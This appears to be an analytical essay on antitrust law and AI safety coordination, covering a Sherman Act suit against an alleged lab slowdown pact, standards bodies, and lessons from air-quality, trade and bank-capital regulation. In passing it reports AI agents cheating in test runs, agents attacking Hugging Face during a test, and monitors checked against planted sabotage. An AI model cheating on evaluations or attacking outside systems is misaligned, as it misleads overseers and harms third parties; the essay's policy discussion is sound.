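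The plaintiffs suing over the AI slowdown pact rely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Price-fixing cases usually require plaintiffs to uncover a secret agreement. In this case, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and Musk's "Dario is right" and the favourable replies from Altman and Hassabis as acceptances. They also cite OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

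Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. They don't need to, because under *Professional Engineers* even sincere safety concerns don't excuse an agreement that restricts competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, which is lobbying that antitrust law protects anyway.

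The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Companies that independently reach the same decision have not broken section 1, and "Dario is right" is an opinion rather than a commitment. Altman did commit OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, but that step was only to admit outside evaluators. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it among the companies working together.

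Later events could help either side. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay as its own decision, and a company may lawfully delay its own work. But if several defendants announce delays, the plaintiffs can argue that the companies are carrying out their agreement, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is being careful or keeping a promise to its rivals.

The damages are also uncertain. The plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for worse models than competition would have produced. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, for example, each subscriber would overpay by $1 a month. Ten million subscribers would overpay by $120 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. To prove the 5%, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the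 agreement. They concede that the agreement has not yet affected any product, because development takes months, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. This argument supports their request for a court order better than their claim for damages, since a court can issue an order to prevent a threatened loss.

Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that Meta and Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal to coordinate, and that the plaintiffs did not sue them. This would help the defendants under the rule of reason, because a subscriber could switch to Meta's models if OpenAI's improved too slowly, but it would make no difference under the per se rule.

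According to Levine, by 3 October the four companies had received the complaint but not responded, and no court had certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

The lawsuit could influence the companies before any judge rules on it. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing models together and sharing safety information, even when this would clearly do good. For example, a lawyer worried about triple damages may cancel a meeting that engineers planned only to compare methods of detecting sabotage.

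### Hovenkamp on standards bodies

Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American scholar of antitrust law, believes that companies can avoid much of this danger with a properly constructed standards body. He argued this in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem, three days before the lawsuit. Hovenkamp considers legislation too political and too slow to keep up with AI. He also doubts that lawsuits after the event are enough, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why so many industries have standards bodies that set rules in advance.

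He does not want the companies simply to agree to restrain innovation. He argues that competitors can't be trusted to choose the best amount of innovation for society, because they will choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much lower.

This is convincing for ordinary products, but less so when the product endangers outsiders, because competition may then push companies to release it too quickly. Suppose competing companies release a new generation of models every 6 months, but would earn the highest joint profit by agreeing to release one every 18 months. Competition comes closer to the best interval for society if that interval is 9 months, while the agreement comes closer if it is 15 months. The companies don't have much reason to aim for society's best interval in either case, so Hovenkamp's distrust of them is still justified. He allows that a powerful enough threat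 might overcome the courts' usual resistance to such agreements.

Courts have been much friendlier to standards. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States. According to Hovenkamp, the Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring, but became extremely suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s. Today courts apply the rule of reason to standard setting unless it is merely a cover for a cartel.

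Hovenkamp regards *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, as the leading decision on how a standards body must behave. The National Sanitation Foundation rejected a manufacturer's design, and the manufacturer sued and lost. The court said a challenger must show either that the body discriminated against it in approving products, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". A developer whose model failed the Standards Authority's test would probably lose a similar case if the test was relevant to a real danger and was the same for every developer. Hovenkamp adds that the members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product the body has identified as unsafe.

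The protection has limits, and it did not cover the steel companies that packed the vote on plastic conduit. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after competitors used false statements to get it to disapprove a rival's safety device. The Standards Authority could face similar liability, so it would have reason to check what its founders' engineers tell it about other companies' models.

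### An exemption or guidance?

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine cooperation but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

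Their reasons differed. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought advance regulation would be better than private cooperation, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because agencies that could excuse a restraint for safety might later excuse one for whatever other social goal was in fashion. Hanley and Rao also prefer structured safety talks to an exemption.

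The guidance could be a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the agency says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The agency's answer would reassure cautious lawyers, but it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so even a favourable one could not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

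Congress has given joint research some protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government risk only single damages instead of triple. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, discusses the act in connection with testing and validating products before they go on sale. An agreement to do less research would be much harder to fit under the act, which is meant to encourage research.

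Two cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that government supervision can also protect a self-regulator from antitrust suits. In *Silver* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to a securities dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court let the dealer sue under antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because Congress had given the Commission authority over them. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor under its founders' current plan. The abandoned executive order would not have solved this by itself, since only Congress can exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

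### Four agreements, from a shared test to a limit on training

The legal danger of an agreement depends mostly on what the companies give up.

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to test their monitors on the same 1,000 planted acts of sabotage. A court would almost certainly accept the agreement, because each company could still release a model whatever the result, and customers could compare the products more easily. The agreement would be riskier if the companies tested each other's unreleased models, because each would learn how good a rival's model is and perhaps when it will go on sale. According to Lawfare, such close cooperation faces greater legal uncertainty. The companies could reduce the risk by having an independent laboratory run the tests and give each company only its own results.

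Now suppose the companies agree not to release any agent that cheats in more than 5% of Gray Swan's test runs. In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would pass, while Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would fail. This is a real restriction, because buyers could no longer choose a cheaper agent from these companies that cheats more often. But each company could sell its agent as soon as it met the standard, and would have good reason to meet it quickly. The agreement would probably survive the rule of reason if the companies could show why they chose 5% instead of, say, 10%, which Neon would pass. The legal risk would be even lower if they only certified agents that met the standard and let buyers decide whether to require the certificate.

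An agreement on a release date is much riskier. If the companies promise to release nothing before 1 March to give everyone time for testing, a company whose model is ready in January has to hold it back, and its customers wait two months for no gain in safety. The agreement restricts output directly, so a court might condemn it without a full inquiry. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would struggle to explain why they didn't agree on a minimum test result instead, which would let the ready model out in January and keep an unsafe one back beyond March.

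The hardest case is a limit on training, such as a one-year agreement that no company will train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A minimum safety standard for finished products can't replace this limit if the danger arises during development. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test and had not been sold to customers. The usual objection to a restrictive agreement, that a less restrictive one would work as well, is therefore weaker for a training limit than for an agreed release date.

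But the training limit also conflicts most directly with *Professional Engineers*. In the minimum test result example, safety improves because fewer agents cheat, and the companies still compete to build good ones. The safety benefit of a training limit comes from the loss of competition itself, because slower progress gives safety research time to catch up. The companies would have to defend the agreement by arguing that competition makes AI advance too fast. The benefit also goes largely to people outside the market, whereas courts applying the rule of reason look mainly at the effects on buyers.

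Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping to the limit, but training plans are among the most valuable secrets that competitors could exchange. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting only whether a company had complied. Another Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. It quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. The developer can say this publicly and still decide alone, but if its rivals respond with promises of their own, a court may find an agreement.

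The limit would be closer to an ordinary standard if it were conditional. For example, the companies could agree not to start a large training run until an independent evaluator confirmed that their security and monitoring were adequate. A company with better safeguards could start earlier, so the companies would still compete. This resembles the thresholds that Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power, though he wants a government agency to enforce them. Courts have little experience with standards that restrict research instead of products, and might still object.

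Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, because developers that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. The form of pacing that carries the most legal risk when developers arrange it privately would then need no antitrust exemption.

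## Which parts of a safety standard can be decided without weighing economic effects?

Whether Congress or a private body limits AI development, someone has to turn the limit into a specification that developers can follow. This means deciding how to measure the danger, what result is acceptable, which developers the standard covers, when they must comply, who checks them and who pays. Economic considerations affect all six decisions, but in very different ways.

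### Six decisions about a cyberattack test

Suppose a standards body wants to know whether a new model would help people carry out cyberattacks. Testers build 400 copies of vulnerable computer systems on an isolated network, ask the model to break into each one, and count the successes. Whether a break-in worked doesn't depend on any company's profits. But the testers have to decide how much to spend on computing power. If the model breaks into 10% of the systems when they spend $10 on each, and 40% when they spend $1,000, both figures are correct. Which one matters depends on what real attackers can afford, so the testers need economic information about criminals and foreign intelligence services, though not about the developer.

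A more precise estimate also costs more. If the testers try 100 systems and the model breaks into 40, its true success rate probably lies between 30% and 50%. If they try 400 and it breaks into 160, the range narrows to 35–45%, but the cost rises from $100,000 to $400,000.

The body must also choose between measuring everything the model can do and measuring only what it adds to tools that attackers already have. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals and Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks both take existing tools into account. If a free open-weight model already breaks into 35% of the systems and the new model breaks into 40%, the new model adds only five percentage points. A standard based on this difference can be written without weighing a company's profits, but its results still depend on what the company's competitors have released.

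Choosing the acceptable result is harder. Suppose specialists estimate that attackers using the model would carry out 40 additional serious attacks a year with no safeguards, 8 with a light filter and 4 with a strict one. Security teams also use the model to find and fix flaws. They would prevent 6 attacks a year with the light filter but only 1 with the strict one, which blocks much of their work. The net increase is therefore 2 attacks with the light filter and 3 with the strict one. The body can count the security teams' loss of access as a loss of safety, without considering anyone's revenue. However, keeping the model off the market would mean no increase. To justify allowing a release, the body has to value something besides preventing attacks, such as the model's usefulness in medicine or business.

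A standard's coverage can depend only on how dangerous a model is. Every developer could try its model on 20 sample systems, at a cost of $20,000, and take the full test only if the model broke into more than two of them. A revenue threshold like California's would explicitly make coverage depend on economics.

Economic cost matters most obviously in setting the deadline, because a developer needs time to build a filter and its customers need time to adjust. But delay also allows more attacks. If security teams would prevent 7 attacks a year with the unfiltered model, that model causes a net increase of 33 attacks a year, compared with 2 for the lightly filtered version. A six-month grace period would therefore allow about 15 more attacks, which whoever sets the deadline has to weigh against the developer's costs.

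The body has to consider incentives when it chooses who checks the developer, because a tester whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to make the test easy. The body could assign testers by lot and pay them from a common fund, though the testers may still need the developer's engineers to get the best performance out of the model.

Who pays is almost entirely an economic question, since a $400,000 test gives the same information whether the developer or taxpayers pay for it. But a smaller budget makes the test less precise. If the legislature provides only $100,000, the testers are back to 100 systems and a range of 30% to 50%, so they can't tell whether the model meets a limit of 45%. Anyone who wants to separate the standard from its funding should therefore secure the budget before relying on the test.

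### Clean air without regard to cost

American air-quality law has kept some of these decisions separate for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common outdoor air pollutants, which must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA tightened the limits for ozone and particles in 1997, companies and several states sued, arguing among other things that it should have considered the cost.

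In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. The companies had argued that a very expensive limit could close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty would also harm people's health. The Court called this "unquestionably true", but held that Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere in the Clean Air Act. States can consider cost when they decide which factories and other sources must reduce their emissions. The EPA can also consider feasibility when it sets deadlines, and may give an area up to ten years to comply, plus two one-year extensions.

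Justice Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for keeping cost out of the limit itself. Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, so nobody could know what compliance would cost. In 1970, opponents of a 90% cut in car emissions warned that it could destroy the industry. Carmakers then developed the catalytic converter, which helped cut emissions sharply without the predicted disaster. A regulator could make a similar mistake by relaxing an AI standard because today's filters block too many customers, if developers would have built better filters under pressure.

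Fourteen years later, in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court required the EPA to consider cost under a different clause of the same Act. Congress had told the agency to regulate power plants' emissions of hazardous pollutants, such as mercury, if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that it was, and treated cost as irrelevant to that decision. It estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could quantify from reducing the hazardous pollutants were $4 million to $6 million, although reductions in other pollutants raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

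The Court held, by five votes to four, that "appropriate" regulation requires at least some attention to cost from the start, though not a formal cost-benefit analysis. The EPA had argued that it could consider cost later, when deciding how strictly to regulate. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote both opinions, compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without considering cost because one plans to consider it later, when deciding whether to upgrade the sound system. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the EPA had considered cost repeatedly at later stages, and that the final rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

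The two cases show that whether regulators can consider cost depends heavily on the statute's wording. An AI law that required "appropriate" safeguards would probably let developers argue about cost from the beginning, while one that required safeguards sufficient to protect the public from serious cyberattacks might not. The cases also differ in how much relief was available later. Under the air-quality limits, a state can spare a struggling factory and demand more from others. But once the EPA decided to regulate power plants, it had to impose certain minimum standards regardless of cost, based on what the cleanest 12% of plants in each group had already achieved. The argument for leaving cost until later is strongest when later decisions can still take it into account.

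### Costs that nobody mentions

Ozone and fine particles cause some harm at any concentration above zero, so if health is the only consideration, it is hard to explain why the EPA sets one limit instead of a slightly lower one. Coglianese and Marchant raised this problem in *Principled Standard-Setting Requires Consideration of More than Science*, a brief to the Supreme Court on behalf of twenty academics and scientists. They noted that many scholars suspected the EPA of already considering cost without admitting it, and they wanted the agency to be able to weigh cost, fairness and competing risks openly. In their later paper, *Shifting Sands*, they argued that the EPA had changed its reasoning when convenient, and that Congress would probably have to amend the law.

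An unstated preference for a less expensive rule could affect the numbers used to set a safety standard, as the EPA's 1978 limit for lead in air shows. The agency wanted to keep 99.5% of young children below 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and calculated that this required an average of 15. It attributed 12 of those to sources other than air, such as paint, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, so the EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre. Some of the studies it cited put the contribution from other sources as high as 14.4, which would have left only 0.6 for air and made the limit 0.3, five times stricter. The choice of 99.5% was also a judgement, and it left about 20,600 children in central urban areas above the threshold.

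None of this proves that the EPA secretly considered cost. Katzen (2016), who headed the White House office that reviewed the 1997 limits, recalls in *What Appears Obvious Is Not Necessarily So* that officials first discussed what the science implied about the level and only then what timetable was realistic. She argues that people draw lines about health all the time without thinking of money, as when doctors choose between treatments with different risks. Guzy (2016), in *Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, also disputes the charge of secrecy and says that the system has protected health well. But Katzen lists the "ease of implementing the selected standard" among the factors in the judgement, and a limit that is easy to implement is often cheaper.

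The Supreme Court answered that proof that an administrator had secretly considered costs would be a reason to cancel a limit, but not to change the law. Such proof would be very hard to find, because an administrator can nearly always cite scientific uncertainty, rather than cost, as the reason for a limit. Oren (1999) quotes an EPA administrator as saying that "the real question is one of judgment".

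Katzen accepts evidence that keeping cost out of the decision does not always make limits stricter. In 2015, for example, the EPA set the ozone limit at 70 parts per billion. At the midpoints of its estimates for the country outside California, this brought net benefits of $3 billion. A limit of 65 would have cost far more but brought net benefits of $6.5 billion. One likely reason the EPA did not choose 65 is that most of the estimated health benefits came from reducing particles, which measures against ozone also do. The EPA doesn't count such side benefits when it sets a limit for ozone alone. A body setting a narrow AI standard could make the same mistake. If securing a model's files against theft also prevented its misuse for biological weapons, a body that considered only cyberattacks would undervalue the measure.

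### A limit that changed with the administration

The recent history of the soot limit shows how much room for judgement remains. In 2020 the EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, relying on the average concentration across a group of health studies, which was 13.5. In 2024, under a new president and with additional studies, it lowered the limit to 9, just below 9.3, the lowest average in any key study. Most of the EPA's scientific advisers had recommended a limit between 8 and 10, while a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough.

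Testing AI models involves a similar choice. If ten teams test a model and break into an average of 20% of the systems, but the best team breaks into 45%, the standards body has to decide whether to use the average, which describes a typical attacker, or the best result, which describes a skilled one. A body that privately wanted to spare a developer could choose the average and give a respectable technical reason.

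The next administration asked a federal appeals court to cancel the 2024 limit, partly because the EPA had ignored cost. In June 2026 the court unanimously refused (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The companies had argued that the EPA should consider cost when deciding whether to revise a limit, even if it could not do so when setting one. The court rejected this distinction because cost would have the same effect at either stage (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, FindLaw). The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review that part of the ruling.

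The limit survived, but the EPA had not begun to apply it properly. The agency missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for identifying areas with too much soot, according to the environmental consultancy ALL4. In April ten states and several local governments sued it for failing to implement the limit, Utility Dive reports. The law can therefore require a limit to be set without considering cost, while a reluctant government delays the work needed to implement it. An AI standard would be just as vulnerable if one agency set a strict pass mark and another never appointed testers.

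### Food safety and trade

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food, pests and disease. Each country chooses its own level of protection, and may even aim for zero risk. But it must base its rules on a scientific risk assessment, and the rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to reach the chosen level. A country that objects to a rule has to show that another measure would give the same protection, be technically and economically feasible, and restrict trade significantly less.

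In the cyberattack example, suppose the body accepts a net increase of 2 attacks a year. It could ban foreign models, or it could require the light filter, which meets the target and leaves buyers more choice. Under the WTO's approach, the body would have to choose the filter, but nobody could make it accept 5 attacks instead of 2 on the grounds that this would help trade. Economic effects therefore influence the choice of measure far more than they influence the level of protection.

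Even as written, the agreement doesn't fully separate the choice of a level of protection from economic effects. Countries are supposed to consider the aim of minimising harm to trade when they choose that level. For animal and plant diseases, but not for human health, they must also consider economic factors such as lost production and the cost of control.

A government can also favor domestic producers through the level of protection it chooses. Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to keep out fish diseases, but admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban. It found that Australia had not done a proper risk assessment, and it treated the unexplained difference in the rules for salmon and the other fish as a sign of a disguised restriction on trade. The same comparison could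 expose a biased AI standard. A government that required foreign models to block 90% of break-in attempts, but domestic ones only 60%, would have to point to a difference in risk that justified the gap.

A WTO ruling against a safety standard doesn't always change the standard. In another 1998 case, the Appellate Body found that the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle lacked an adequate risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban and their level of protection, but European exporters of other goods faced retaliatory tariffs, which the WTO allowed the United States to impose on about $117 million of trade a year.

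When scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional measure, as long as it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. This would suit AI, because a regulator may have to act on a worrying test result before anyone knows how well the test predicts real attacks.

### Bank capital and fair competition

Banking supervisors openly considered economic effects when they set the Basel capital accord of 1988. Their stated aims were to make international banks sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries. American banks had complained that stricter capital rules at home would lose them business to Japanese rivals, which operated with less capital. A common minimum addressed that complaint, which made the safety rule easier to accept. For the same reason, an AI developer may support a delay that applies to all its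 rivals.

Capital is the money that shareholders stand to lose before depositors do. The accord required each bank to have capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Ordinary loans to companies counted in full, home mortgages counted at half their value, and the debt of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did not count at all. With $8 of capital, a bank could make $100 of company loans or $200 of mortgage loans, or buy any amount of such government debt.

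A bank that was $1 short of its required capital had to raise more or cut its company lending by $12.50. Economists therefore looked for effects on lending, and their results differed for Japanese and American banks. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren reported in 1997 that when Japanese share prices fell, Japanese banks with too little capital substantially reduced their lending in the United States. American banks had moved from loans into government debt in the early 1990s, but Allen Berger and Gregory Udell found little support in 1994 for the idea that the new risk weights had caused the change. A recession had also reduced demand for loans.

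In 1999 a working group of the Basel Committee reviewed this research. The average capital ratio of large banks in the main industrial countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the group could not establish how much of this the accord had caused. It found some evidence that a shortage of capital had limited lending in the United States and Japan during downturns. It also found that banks were increasingly rearranging their assets to satisfy the rules without becoming safer. Loans to strong and weak companies required the same amount of capital, so a bank could sell the safer loans and keep the riskier ones.

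Competition between countries also affected the definition of capital. Supervisors could let banks count up to 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This helped Japanese banks, which owned a lot of shares, until share prices fell and reduced their capital. The common figure of 8% made banks look more alike than they were. AI developers could likewise agree on a common pass mark and then argue over which attempts count as a successful break-in.

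### Why AI is harder to separate

The institutions that protect air-quality limits from economic pressure work slowly. The EPA must thoroughly review its limits every five years, and revising one of them took almost three years, from 2021 to 2024. By contrast, Moonshot's score on its own hacking test more than doubled between the Kimi models it announced in July and October 2026. A ten-year deadline would be meaningless for a product that is replaced within months. Mueller and Yoo note that detailed specifications give clear guidance but become obsolete sooner. A standards body could respond by keeping its target for real attacks fixed and letting specialists replace the test whenever newer models make it obsolete.

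An air-quality limit restricts the total pollution from many sources, so a state can ask for larger cuts where they are cheapest, but a cyberattack test applies to each model, so one developer can't make up for another's failure by doing better. The test also covers far fewer companies, and the people setting the pass mark may know which of them it would help. If they know that three leading models break into 20%, 28% and 41% of the systems, they also know that the second model would pass with a limit of 35% but fail with a limit of 25%. The body could avoid some of this by setting the limit before it sees any scores, but members who work for developers may already know how their own companies' models scored.

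Developers often build the tests as well. Moonshot designed the test that measured the effect of its own precautions, whereas polluters don't normally run the health studies behind an air-quality limit. Yoo points out that the standard for automated driving lists seven kinds of validation, including simulation, closed courses and public roads, because each can miss things that another catches. For the cyberattack test, a government laboratory could keep some of the systems secret so that developers can't train on them, and investigators could compare the scores with attacks that criminals later carry out. Both steps would make it harder for a developer to profit from an easy test.

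Acceptable risk is the hardest of the six decisions to settle for AI. In the air-quality case, Breyer wrote that regulators may consider how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates in a given context, because we call football equipment safe at a level of danger that would make drinking water unsafe. People have had time to form such expectations about football and water, but they have no comparable experience of AI agents that attack computers. Experts can't supply the answer either when they disagree as widely as Huang and Amodei do.

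A legislature could set a numerical limit for the more ordinary dangers, such as a net increase of no more than two serious attacks a year from any one model. It would probably consider the model's economic benefits when choosing the limit, and could do so in public. Specialists could then work out which test result corresponds to that limit, and revise this threshold as models and defences change, without asking each time what the developer can afford.
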